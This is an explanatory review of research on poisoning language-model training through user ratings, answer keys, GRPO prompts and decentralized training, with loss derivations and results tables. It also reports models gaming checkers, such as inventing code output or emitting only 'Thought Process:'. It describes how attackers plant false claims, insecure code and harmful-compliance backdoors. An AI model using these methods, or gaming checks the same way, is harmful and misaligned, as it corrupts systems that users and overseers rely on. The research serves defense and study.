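Many chat products let anyone with an account type a prompt and give the answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The dishonest annotator in Rando and Tramèr's experiment had a job that fed directly into the training data, while Hilel and colleagues asked what a person could do with only an ordinary account. Their attacker can't see the model's weights, the rest of the training data or other people's ratings, and the model writes every response. The provider later trains the model on the rated conversations. The attacker wants the new model to repeat a false claim, or write insecure code, when other people ask ordinary questions.

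Chatbots that learn from the public have long had hostile raters. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), which used a new benchmark and data from a deployed system, describes trolls as users who misbehave repeatedly. Methods that estimated how far to trust each user therefore worked better than methods that assessed each example separately. A careful attacker would probably be harder to detect than a troll, because giving an answer a thumbs-up breaks no rule.

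### What the prompt has to do

If someone asks plainly about an animal that doesn't exist, the model will rarely describe it as real, so the attacker has almost no false answers to upvote. Hilel and colleagues get around this with a prompt that contains the false answer and a harmless one and tells the model to pick one at random. The attacker then upvotes the false answer or downvotes the harmless one, depending on which appears. The model still produces the text, but by copying a sentence the attacker wrote. This gives the attacker much of the control over responses that on-policy sampling would otherwise remove.

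According to Hilel and colleagues, a useful prompt resembles the question other people will ask later and makes the wanted answer fairly likely but not certain. If p now stands for the probability of that answer under the attacker's prompt, the factor p(1 − p) from the two-response example explains why the answer should be likely but not certain, since the factor is largest when p = 1/2.

Resemblance matters because training changes the model's answers to the attacker's prompt, while the attacker wants to change its answers to the plain question. If p is the probability of the false answer under the attacker's prompt and a fraction c of the change carries over, the effect on the plain question is proportional to c × p(1 − p). Suppose the false answer has a probability of 0.001 when someone asks plainly. Rating answers to the plain question gives c = 1 and a product of about 0.001. A prompt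 that raises p to 0.5 but carries over only a fifth of its effect gives 0.05, about 50 times as much, and it would still have the larger effect at any c above 0.004. The instruction that raises p also makes the prompt less like the plain question, which lowers c.

The odds don't have to be exactly even. Hilel and colleagues found that their prompt produced the false answer 43% of the time with GPT-5, 47% with a Qwen 2.5 model and 68% with Zephyr-7B, an open model. At 68%, p(1 − p) is still 0.22, or 87% of its maximum. They did not retrain GPT-5, so the 43% figure shows only that a commercial model would write the responses the attack needs.

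### A loss for single ratings

DPO needs two responses to the same prompt, but a thumbs-up rates only one. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, a loss that works with single ratings. Hilel and colleagues used it for most of their experiments.

For a response with a thumbs-up, the loss falls as the response becomes likelier than it was under the starting model. For a response with a thumbs-down, the loss falls as the response becomes less likely. Either way, KTO compares the change with the policy's overall drift, and the loss levels off once the change is large. In symbols,

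$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\lambda_y-v(x,y)\big],$$

$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(\log\rho(y)-z_0)\big)&\text{for a thumbs-up}\\[2pt]\lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-\log\rho(y))\big)&\text{for a thumbs-down.}\end{cases}$$

As before, ρ(y) is how many times more likely the response is now than under the starting model. The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model. The weights λ<sub>D</sub> and λ<sub>U</sub> set how much thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs count, respectively, and λ<sub>y</sub> is the weight for the rating that y received. If the policy makes an upvoted response more likely only through a crude change that also moves it further from the starting model overall, z₀ rises too and cancels the gain.

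Differentiating the loss shows how hard one rating pushes. With u = β(log ρ − z₀), the push on the log-probability of a response has strength λβσ(u)(1 − σ(u)). At the start u is zero, so the strength is λβ/4. In the two-response example, the policy produces the target with probability p, and an upvote moves the target's logit by (1 − p)λβ/4. It produces the ordinary response with probability 1 − p, and a downvote then moves the target's logit by pλβ/4. If both weights are λ, the expected push is

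$$p(1-p)\frac{\lambda\beta}{4}+(1-p)p\,\frac{\lambda\beta}{4}=\frac{\lambda\beta}{2}\,p(1-p).$$

This is the same factor as before. Razin and colleagues proved their general theorem for the policy gradient and PPO but not for KTO, so the support for the factor here comes from the simplified example.

The factor p in an upvote's contribution comes from sampling. It limits how often the attacker gets a useful response, but not how much training on that response changes the model once it is in the log. An upvoted answer that had a 1% chance of appearing moves its own logit about twice as much as one that had a 50% chance. The answer's rarity therefore gives no further protection to a provider that trains on stored conversations.

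The weights given to ratings in training can amplify an attacker's influence. Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend giving the rarer kind of rating more weight. With ten thumbs-downs for every thumbs-up, each thumbs-up would get a weight of 10 to 15. In a product whose users mostly complain, one hostile thumbs-up could then affect training as much as ten or more ordinary thumbs-downs.

KTO also gives little weight to examples whose ρ is extremely high or low. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this helps with noisy feedback, since an upvoted response that has become very unlikely may have the wrong label. However, this wouldn't filter out elicited answers. An answer that starts with a probability of 50% can at most double in probability, so with β = 0.1 an upvote on it keeps over 99% of its initial strength unless the overall drift is large.

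Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that when people disagree about the same two responses, KTO with equal weights moves toward the majority's choice. DPO, by contrast, favors the minority's choice in some cases. Following the majority helps with questions that many people rate, but an attacker can pick a question that nobody else is rating and be the majority.

### What the attack achieved

In the main experiments, Hilel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B on 2,000 rated examples. The attacker supplied 10% of them, and a public preference dataset stood in for ordinary users. Training updated a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to the model. The tests left out the attacker's instruction. In multiple-choice tests, the model chose between the attacker's answer and a sound one. In open-ended tests, GPT-4o judged the model's answers.

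| Target | Test | Loss | Attacker's examples | Answers the attacker wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional entity | Multiple choice | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 51%, or 65% with the plain question added to the prompt |
| Fake financial news | Multiple choice | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 81% |
| Fake financial news | Multiple choice | KTO | 100, plus 10,000 clean | 73% |
| Insecure code | Multiple choice | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 53% |
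| Insecure code | Open-ended | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 60% |
| False facts | Open-ended | KTO | 5,000 of 10,000 | 16% |
| Fictional entity | Multiple choice | DPO | 200 of 2,000 | 11% |
| Fictional entity | Open-ended | DPO | 200 of 2,000 | 5% |

Before training, the model chose the claim about a fictional entity 5% of the time and the fake news 34% of the time. Hilel and colleagues argue that the high baseline makes the news result conservative, because the attack had to overcome a noisy starting point. But with a higher baseline, the model also needs a smaller shift to reach a given rate. The attack multiplied the odds of the model choosing the claim about a fictional entity by about 20 to 35, and the odds of it choosing the fake news by about eight.

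Scores on a short test of general knowledge stayed about the same, so a provider that checked only general ability would have noticed nothing. The insecure code turned off a security check on web connections, and the programs still did what the user asked for.

The result with 10,000 clean examples suggests that the number of hostile ratings matters more than their share. Hilel and colleagues hypothesize that this is because the attacker's ratings all push in one direction, while ordinary feedback concerns other subjects and barely opposes them. Rando and Tramèr concluded that the share matters more for their backdoor, but their clean data dealt with the same behavior as the attack, since the honest comparisons taught the model to prefer harmless answers. Both conclusions could be right if honest feedback dilutes an attack on something many users rate but does little against one on an obscure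 subject.

### Choosing a false claim and volunteering it

False facts mostly failed to appear when the model answered freely. When Hilel and colleagues used training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, with 10% to 40% from the attacker, the model went back to its original answers. The 16% in the table comes from a preliminary run in which the attacker supplied half of the data, a share of a provider's feedback that a person with one account is unlikely to reach. The team's conference poster gives lower figures for large volumes of data, 11% for fictional entities and 8% for fake news.

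The gap between the multiple-choice and free-answer tests is roughly what the odds would predict. Suppose training multiplies the odds of a false claim by 35 everywhere. In a multiple-choice test, the claim's probability rises from 5% to 65%. If the model would volunteer the claim once in a million free answers, it now does so about once in 29,000. Insecure code is much more likely to appear even before this training, because programmers often write it and the model has seen plenty of it. Hilel and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that it is easier to make a model prefer something it already does than to add a new idea that contradicts what it knows.

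The multiple-choice test also resembles the attack. In both, the prompt presents a false statement beside a sound one and the model picks between them. Some of the measured effect may be a learned preference between statements shown in the prompt, which would not help the attacker when a user simply asks a question. Training also differed between the tests. The multiple-choice results came from one pass through the data, and the open-ended results came from three passes with a learning rate (the size of each update) one fifth as large, which Hilel and colleagues chose to keep the model from collapsing. There may be no single trained model that shows both sets of results.

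### How behavior moves between prompts

Developers have a deliberate way to make behavior from one prompt appear under another. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced *context distillation* as an alternative to placing a long, fixed prompt in front of every conversation, which uses up part of the model's limited input. The model reads the extra text C and acts as a teacher, and a student that doesn't see C learns to give the same answers. *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023) writes the loss as a KL divergence:

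$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(y\mid C,x)\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

In *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022), the teacher and student start as the same model and differ only in their inputs and outputs. In one application, the teacher writes out its reasoning before answering, and the student learns to give the final answer directly.

This loss sets a target for the plain question x, whereas feedback training on the attacker's conversations raises the probability of the false answer given both x and C, the instruction to choose at random. That training changes the answer to x alone only because the same weights handle both prompts. The model could earn good ratings by learning to favor whichever option comes first, which wouldn't affect its answer to x alone, or by learning to associate the subject with the claim, which would. Adding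 the plain question to the attacker's prompt probably encourages that association, which fits the rise from 51% to 65%.

With the right loss, on-policy training can be highly effective at moving behavior from a prompt into the weights. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports that on-policy context distillation outperformed the off-policy version on math problems and text games, including on tasks outside the training distribution.

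A provider could accidentally perform context distillation for the attacker. If it shortened users' prompts before training and cut the attacker's instruction, the model would train on the false answer as a response to the plain question. Nobody has tested this version of the attack, but experiments on reward hacking suggest that it could be powerful. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* reports that misbehavior increased strongly when a model wrote responses under a prompt that encouraged misbehavior and then trained on them without the encouragement. Generating responses without the encouragement and training on them with it reduces misbehavior. This is a possible defense, related to inoculation prompting.

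In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, the harmful version of the swap raised reward hacking even though training reinforced only honest outcomes. The model wrote about cheating more than usual in its reasoning for those examples, and training reinforced that reasoning along with the outcomes. A provider that inspected only the final answers would have found nothing wrong.

### DPO and the missing loop

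Hilel and colleagues report a far smaller effect from the attack under DPO than under KTO, although they describe the effects as comparable. With the same share of hostile data, the false claim reached 51% or 65% in multiple-choice tests under KTO, and their figure for DPO is 11%. They don't make clear whether 11% is the final rate or the increase over the original model, but the difference is large either way.

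The loss functions alone don't obviously explain the difference. At the start of training, DPO's gradient with respect to the log-probability of each response in a pair has size β/2. For a single rated response under KTO, with both weights set to 1, it has size β/4, so with the same β, DPO should have started with the larger gradient. The training settings, such as the learning rate, may matter more. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO usually works best with a learning rate two to ten times that of DPO, and they recommend starting at 0.000005. Hilel and colleagues used 0.0001, 20 times that starting value, for the KTO runs behind the multiple-choice results. KTO with a lower learning rate might have produced a weaker attack, and DPO with a higher one might have produced a stronger attack.

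All of these runs were offline. The log was fixed before training began, and a script seems to have assembled at least part of it from prepared responses instead of recording a live conversation. This shortcut is reasonable because the models did produce such responses when asked in the elicitation tests. But no updated model went back to users for another round of ratings. Further rounds could help the attacker, who would no longer need the special prompt once the claim started to appear in answers to plain questions. They could also help the provider, because honest users would see the claim and some would downvote it.

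Hilel and colleagues say they contacted major providers about the attack. As of December 2026, no provider appears to have published a response, and no independent team appears to have repeated the experiments. The experiments also do not cover a provider that uses ratings to train a reward model, as Meta did, instead of training on them directly.

### Ratings that shape the next round

The closest experiment to the missing loop, though it has no attacker, is in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model using KTO. In each round, the latest version talked to simulated users, who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and KTO used those ratings to produce the next version. Some simulated users rewarded harmful answers, such as encouragement to continue a bad habit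 or confirmation of a trip booking that had failed.

The starting model had been through safety training and almost never gave such answers, except in some requests for advice. Nobody wrote prompts to make them likely, so the process relied on random sampling to find them. It still found them within a few rounds, and the answers grew more extreme as training continued. This fits the two-response example, in which a small p slows the first steps without stopping them. Thousands of conversations also consistently rewarded the same kind of answer. One person with 100 ratings would have much less influence.

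Williams and colleagues then made most of the simulated users resistant to bad advice. Even when only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize those users from their background information and behaved well with everyone else. The 2% group's vulnerability worked like a trigger, and Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor that forms without malicious intent. An attacker might be able to create such a backdoor on purpose by always mentioning the same unusual trait, but it would mainly affect other people who mentioned that trait.

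Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, ran a longer loop with smaller models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Each day the model attempted 30 tasks for simulated users, and each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted. In some runs the judge was a separate model that read only the user's request and reaction. One version of this judge wrongly counted polite thanks as success. Three of the five shopping-task runs with that version collapsed after the first night.

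A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to the performance of a model trained on the true outcomes, then slowly declined because too few lessons remained. Across 97 two-week runs, those with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to end with worse results (rank correlation −0.81).

Reading users correctly was not enough when the users were mistaken. In a second test, customers could not see whether the assistant had completed their request, and 80% of the accepted lessons were failures for which they had thanked it. Kongsilp's loop trains mostly on accepted attempts and has no hostile users, so it can't show how many ratings an attacker would need. It does show that a small model can deteriorate quickly when it learns from its own mistakes, and an attacker who praised failures would also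 be training the model on its mistakes.

### Attacks without ratings, and feedback in words

*The Dark Side of Human Feedback* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studied malicious users with even less access, who supply prompts but no ratings and leave a reward model to score the responses. One version of the attack selects prompts that draw out toxic responses the reward model scores highly. Another adds text that steers the response. When such prompts made up 1% of the data, the trained model's toxicity score rose to as much as twice its usual level when a trigger word was present. The doubled level could still be low in absolute terms, but the result shows that removing the rating buttons would not prevent this attack.

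Other training methods would give users more influence than a rating does. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) proposes learning from the user's next message. The same model reads that message and reassesses its earlier answer token by token, and training moves the model toward the reassessment. This closely resembles context distillation, with the user's message as the extra text C. A thumbs-up can only favor an answer the model has already given, whereas a reply can state the answer the user wants.

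Irrelevant replies change the model little under this method because they barely affect its assessment of what it wrote, but a hostile user would write replies that do affect it. The paper acknowledges that the method can't by itself distinguish harmless feedback from adversarial feedback, and suggests adding principles to the prompt for interpreting what users say.

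## Learning from answers that pass a check

A user's rating is an opinion, and nothing obliges the user to give an honest one. Math problems and many programming tasks allow a stricter label, because a program can compare the model's final answer with a known solution. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, built an early training loop around such a check. They used GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, a large set of problems with answers but no worked solutions, and about ten worked examples. The loop has four steps:

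1. The model reads the worked examples and a new problem, then writes out its reasoning and a final answer.
2. A program compares the final answer with the answer key and discards the response if they differ.
3. The developers fine-tune the original model on the responses that remain.
4. The fine-tuned model attempts the problems again, and the cycle repeats until accuracy stops rising.

On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J scored 36.6% with the worked examples alone and 68.8% after this training. It scored 60.0% when fine-tuned to answer without reasoning.

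The loop approximates a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model writes reasoning r and answer a to problem x, and the key lists a*, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_x\mathbb{E}_{(r,a)\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\mathbb{1}(a=a^*)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(r,a\mid x)\big].$$

The indicator 𝟙 is zero for every failure, so STaR never pushes directly against a wrong answer. In the two-response example, the expected push on the target's logit is still the same as when training subtracts the average reward. The policy draws the target with probability p, each draw raises its logit by 1 − p, and the ordinary response contributes nothing, so the expected push is p(1 − p). Failures still become less likely because the probabilities have to sum to one.

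The model made one attempt per problem and chose the most likely token at each step. A wrong entry in the answer key could therefore reinforce a wrong answer only if the model already gave that same answer. Otherwise, the program would discard the response, and the developers would lose one training example.

### Reasoning written backward from the answer

In the basic loop, the model learns nothing from a problem it always gets wrong. To fix this, Zelikman and colleagues added *rationalization*, in which the model sees the problem again with the correct answer marked as a hint and writes reasoning that leads to it. If the response ends in that answer, the developers remove the hint from the prompt and add the response to the training set, as if the model had solved the problem unaided. With rationalization, accuracy on two-digit addition rose from under 1% to 32% after one round, and the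 final CommonsenseQA score rose from 68.8% to 72.5%.

The hint elicits a response that the model would otherwise rarely give, and training then teaches the model to give it without the hint, as in context distillation. Zelikman and colleagues suggest viewing this as off-policy learning, because the model samples the reasoning with the answer provided rather than from the problem alone.

We can infer that a wrong answer key could bypass the protection that sampling provides. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 10, the model reliably gives 10, and the key lists 12. The program marks the model's response as wrong and gives it 12 as a hint, so the model writes an argument for 12. Because the argument ends in 12, it passes the check and enters the training set without the hint. In the two-response example, fine-tuning on a response pushes its logit up by 1 − p, where p is the probability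 that the model gives that response unaided. If p is 0.001 for 12, the push is 0.999, about a thousand times the expected push under the policy gradient.

An attacker would also need the model to produce an argument that ends in the wrong answer. On CommonsenseQA, the model produced usable reasoning for about 39% of the questions it had failed once it was given the correct answer as a hint, judging by the share of training data from each step. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the figure was under 1%. Wrong answers may be harder to justify. Multiple-choice questions probably give the attacker the best chance, because a plausible sentence can support almost any option.

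No published experiment appears to have tested STaR with a deliberately wrong answer key. The closest evidence comes from *Few Shot Rationale Generation using Self-Training with Dual Teachers* (2023), in which one model assigns a label and another writes an explanation for it. When training included a term that ties the explanation to the label, the explanations followed the assigned label even when it was wrong. The paper treats this as desirable because the explanation then shows why the system made its prediction. But it gives only a few examples and doesn't report how often this happened.

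CommonsenseQA also has some doubtful answers. One question asks where a man might be waiting for his wife to arrive from France, and the answer key lists "train station" although "airport" is also an option. Under rationalization, a model that chose the airport would be prompted to argue for the train station. Accuracy still rose, so a few entries like this evidently did little damage overall, but an attacker might care about only one question.

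Rationalization is still used. *SkillFactory* (2025) describes giving a Qwen model the correct answers to problems that were too hard for it, instructing it not to mention the hint, and filtering out responses that contained the word "hint". Leaving out mentions of the hint makes the training text more natural but also removes the easiest way for a reviewer to tell which solutions the model found on its own.

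### Right answers from faulty reasoning

Even with a perfect answer key, the check covers only the final answer. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so random guessing is right 20% of the time, and simple heuristics such as choosing the option closest in meaning to the question reach about 30%. If GPT-J had reasoned soundly on some questions and guessed at random on the others, lucky guesses would have made up about 43% of the passing responses at its initial accuracy of 36.6%, and about 9% at 72.5%. The actual shares are unknown, but the early rounds probably included a lot of bad reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues found responses that merely restated the question as an argument for the answer.

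Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, led the model to reach more correct answers through incorrect reasoning. In arithmetic, its written working became nonsensical and its progress stalled. More varied sampling widens the range of both good solutions and flawed ones that happen to reach the right answer.

Newer models pass checks without doing the task in more systematic ways. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic checking. In one study, models had to infer a general rule from labeled examples, but the checker tested only whether their output gave the right labels. One trained model listed the labels instead of giving a rule on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

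### GRPO and a group of eight

Most current training with checkers uses GRPO or a close variant. For each problem, the model writes a group of responses, and the algorithm scores each one relative to the others. If response i receives reward r<sub>i</sub>, its advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

Suppose the model generates eight responses and two are correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each correct response has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.43, about −0.58. GRPO makes the two correct responses more likely and, unlike STaR, also makes the six wrong ones less likely.

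| Correct responses out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none correct | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none wrong |

If all eight responses succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the group. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Some variants, such as DAPO, discard these groups and use only mixed ones. Zero advantages also limit the effect of a wrong answer key. If the key lists 12 and the model never answers 12, all eight attempts fail and the model learns nothing from them, whereas STaR with rationalization could produce an argument for 12.

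GRPO changes the arithmetic of the two-response example slightly. Let k of the G responses in a group be the target, and let the checker accept only the target. The correct responses push the target's logit up by (1 − p) times their advantage, and the wrong ones push it up by p times the size of theirs. The average push over the group is

$$\frac{1}{G}\Big[k\sqrt{\tfrac{G-k}{k}}\,(1-p)+(G-k)\sqrt{\tfrac{k}{G-k}}\;p\Big]=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G},$$

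which is exactly the standard deviation of the rewards. With groups of eight, the expected push is about 0.0026 at p = 0.001 and 0.46 at p = 0.5. Rare targets therefore still learn far more slowly, by a factor of about 180 compared with 250 for the plain policy gradient. Larger groups weaken the protection. The analysis by Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, implies that the push approaches √(p(1 − p)) as the group grows, which is about 0.03 at p = 0.001.

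### Poisoned prompts and an untouched checker

An attacker who can't alter the checker or write responses can still supply problems. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) added 200 poisoned prompts to training sets of 8,000 math problems, 13,000 science questions or 10,000 programming tasks, roughly 2% of each set. The answer keys were correct and the checker worked as intended.

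Each poisoned prompt combines an ordinary problem with a harmful request and makes the two depend on each other, so a model that refuses the request stops before answering the problem and gets no reward. A model that complies goes on to answer the problem and can get the full reward. The checker examines only that answer, but the reward now also depends on compliance with the request. GRPO compares the responses within a group, giving positive advantages to those that comply and negative ones to refusals.

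The prompts also make the outcome uncertain, so the same group contains both compliance and refusal. Guo and colleagues didn't assume access to the target model, so they tried candidate prompts on several Llama 3 models. They counted a response as a success only if it was harmful and solved the problem, and kept the 200 prompts whose success had the largest standard deviation within a group. GRPO updates the model most on such groups. On three tests of harmful requests, the full method succeeded 65% of the time on average. The average fell to 48% without selecting for high variation, and to 23% without requiring a response to meet both conditions.

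The next table shows how often harmful requests containing the trigger produced a harmful response. The last column gives the model's math scores after training on clean data and after training on poisoned data.

| Model | Before training | After math | After science | After code | Math score, clean / poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.1% | 74.4% | 71.6% | 74.9% | 62.1 / 63.5 |
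| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.9% | 67.1% | 61.9% | 64.3% | 64.7 / 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.1% | 64.3% | 60.5% | 62.8% | 68.5 / 68.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 24.6% | 73.2% | 67.1% | 68.0% | 21.3 / 21.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 9.0% | 75.7% | 72.9% | 76.3% | 37.9 / 38.1 |

The average increase is about 55 percentage points. The 73% loss of safety given in the paper's summary is hard to reconcile with these rates. Larger Qwen models were somewhat less affected. Neither the math scores nor ordinary safety tests would have revealed the attack. On requests without the trigger, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had a safety score of 33.2 after poisoned training and 33.5 after clean training.

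The attack worked about equally well at different dataset sizes as long as the number of poisoned prompts stayed the same. Hilel and colleagues found something similar for user ratings. A plausible reason for the attack's result is that GRPO calculates advantages within the group of answers to one prompt, so a clean math problem neither lowers the reward for compliance on a poisoned prompt nor teaches the model to refuse.

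Fine-tuning on harmful text written by the attacker needed less data than poisoning the prompts used in GRPO. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, 50 fine-tuning examples had about the same effect on familiar types of request as 200 poisoned prompts. But the GRPO backdoor generalized better, succeeding on 81.9% of unfamiliar harmful tasks compared with 38.9% after fine-tuning on 200 examples. Rando and Tramèr saw the same pattern with PPO.

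Long reasoning didn't protect a small version of DeepSeek-R1, a model built to reason at length. After poisoned math training, it gave harmful responses to 84.2% of triggered requests, up from 22.5%. The rate was slightly higher when the reasoning was longer.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the attack's trigger is easier to detect because it is a long set of instructions rather than a single word. A developer who looked for harmful requests in a set of math problems would probably find it. The trigger also makes refusal less certain even before training. Some of what the researchers measured may therefore be a model learning to follow one kind of manipulative prompt more reliably, rather than forming a new association with an arbitrary cue.

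### What "robust by construction" covers

Two months after *Backdoors in RLVR* appeared, Sanderson and colleagues described GRPO as "essentially robust to preference data poisoning by construction". They reason that GRPO with a rule-based checker uses no outside preference labels, so an attacker has none to corrupt. They also assume that one developer runs the whole training process on trusted computers.

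The two claims are compatible. Sanderson and colleagues' argument rules out swapping the "preferred" and "rejected" labels, the attack they tested on DPO and PPO. It doesn't rule out poisoning the problems, as Guo and colleagues did, or the answer key, and developers often take both from public datasets. It also doesn't apply when GRPO uses a reward model trained on human preferences, since an attacker can corrupt those preferences in the same way as for DPO and PPO.

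### When strangers supply the completions

Sanderson and colleagues exclude decentralized training, in which computers with different owners share the work. GRPO suits this arrangement because the participants need to exchange only text, which takes little bandwidth. Each computer generates some responses, receives the rest from others, scores them all against the answer key and updates its own copy of the model. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) showed that a dishonest participant can exploit this by writing a response that has the correct final answer but hides something unwanted in the reasoning.

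The attack works because GRPO computes one advantage for each response and applies it to every token. When the answer is correct and earns the reward, training also reinforces everything written before it. STaR can learn bad reasoning from lucky guesses for the same reason, but here the attacker chooses the bad reasoning and doesn't need the model to produce it.

In the main experiments, one of four participants was malicious, and each trained a Qwen model of about 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers measured how often the honest participants' models reproduced the unwanted content:

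- An arbitrary phrase at the start of the reasoning appeared in nearly 100% of responses within 40 training steps.
- A false equation, in which two and two make five, reached about 90%.
- Program code that loaded a library under the attacker's control exceeded 50%.
- Needlessly long but correct solutions more than doubled the length of responses.

The attacker doesn't need the answer key. In a further test, the attack still worked when the malicious participant generated several solutions, took the most common answer as correct, and built the poisoned response around it.

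Blagoev and colleagues calculate that an attacker who controls a whole group has the most effect when half the responses are poisoned and correct, and the other half are gibberish that receives no reward. This follows from the earlier formula, since the push equals the standard deviation, √(k(G − k))/G, which is largest when k is half of G. When only one fifth of the responses are poisoned, the push still has 80% of its maximum strength. If honest participants supply the rest of the group, the attack weakens as their models improve. When every response is correct, the poisoned ones have an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from them.

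Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 or 0.1 provided little protection and slowed honest learning. A more effective defense partly restored the on-policy condition by having each participant check whether every token in an incoming response was among the 50 most likely at that point under its own model. This stopped the arbitrary phrase and the malicious library but not the long solutions, which the attacker had sampled from the model. It also did not stop the false equation, probably because "5" is among the 50 most likely tokens after "2 + 2 =" even though the model would rarely generate it.

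### Wrong keys and faulty checkers

Answer keys contain errors even when no one has attacked them, and researchers have disagreed about how much these errors matter. Some earlier experiments suggested that models could learn almost as well from entirely wrong answers as from correct ones. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) reexamined the dataset behind one of these results and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. Some matched a valid solution that the key omitted, and others differed from the key only in format.

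A Qwen math model trained with GRPO after the correct answers were removed scored about 9 percentage points lower on a standard test than the same model trained on a clean key. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. When half the key was wrong, five variants of GRPO, including DAPO, did not repair the damage.

The wrong answers in this dataset came from the base model, so it was already reasonably likely to give them. Its average reward was 149% higher with the wrong answer key than with the clean one, because it produced the wrong answers more readily. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop". It suggests that the most effective false answers for an attacker who can edit the key are mistakes the model already tends to make.

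Random answers pushed accuracy 6.7% to 27.8% below that of the untrained model. By the same reasoning, they should have been nearly harmless, since the model would rarely produce them. The damage may have occurred because a rare lucky match carries great weight. In the groups of 16 that Zhu and Kang used, a single accepted response has an advantage of about 3.9, whatever reasoning led to it. The rarity of matches may therefore keep a random key from teaching a specific falsehood but not from badly damaging the model.

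Human errors did similar damage. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected the 62% that contained errors. Models trained on the original version were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than models trained on the corrected one.

Random checker errors are often less serious. Rad and colleagues summarize a checker by J, the share of correct responses it accepts minus the share of incorrect ones it accepts. A checker that accepts 80% of correct responses and 10% of incorrect ones has a J of 0.7. In their model, training improves accuracy when J is positive, though more slowly as J shrinks, and lowers it when J is negative. Their Python programming experiments also showed the effect changing direction at zero. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a Qwen model scored 72.0% on a math test when rewards were randomly flipped for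 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without flips, but a Llama model collapsed at 30%.

J can also be close to 1 on average across the dataset while hiding an error on one problem. If the answer key lists the model's usual mistake as the correct answer to that problem, J is strongly negative there.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested checker errors that a model can learn to exploit. They trained small models on decimal arithmetic with checkers modified in several ways. Rejecting correct answers in a common format only delayed learning, because the model switched to another format. Accepting wrong answers had more varied effects. When the checker accepted any response containing "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker, according to Gupta and Joshi's summary. When the word was "python" instead, accuracy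 fell to 0.6%.

The words "Certainly" and "python" led to different behavior. A model can begin with "Certainly" and still do the arithmetic, although training does little to improve it once every response passes. The model learned to include "python" by writing code that it couldn't run and then inventing the output. Egashira and colleagues found that the damage depended on how often the model initially used the word and how much reward the word added. A checker with very few false passes at first could still cause a complete collapse.

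When the checker accepted answers that were only close to correct, the model stopped learning before it became accurate. By about step 50, the checker was passing nearly every wrong answer, so in almost every group all the answers received the same reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* describes a related experiment in which the checker ignored intermediate steps and most of the final answer. Correct responses and shortcuts received the same reward, so training on a group that contained only those two kinds of response did not favor the correct ones.

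Real checkers sometimes accept wrong answers and sometimes reject correct ones. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based math checkers almost never accept a wrong answer but reject 7% to 14% of correct ones on average, mostly because of format. Software tests tend to make the opposite error and accept wrong answers. For 28.5% of the sampled tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests. One language model used as a checker approved responses that contained only an opening phrase for reasoning. After training against this checker, 94% of the trained model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

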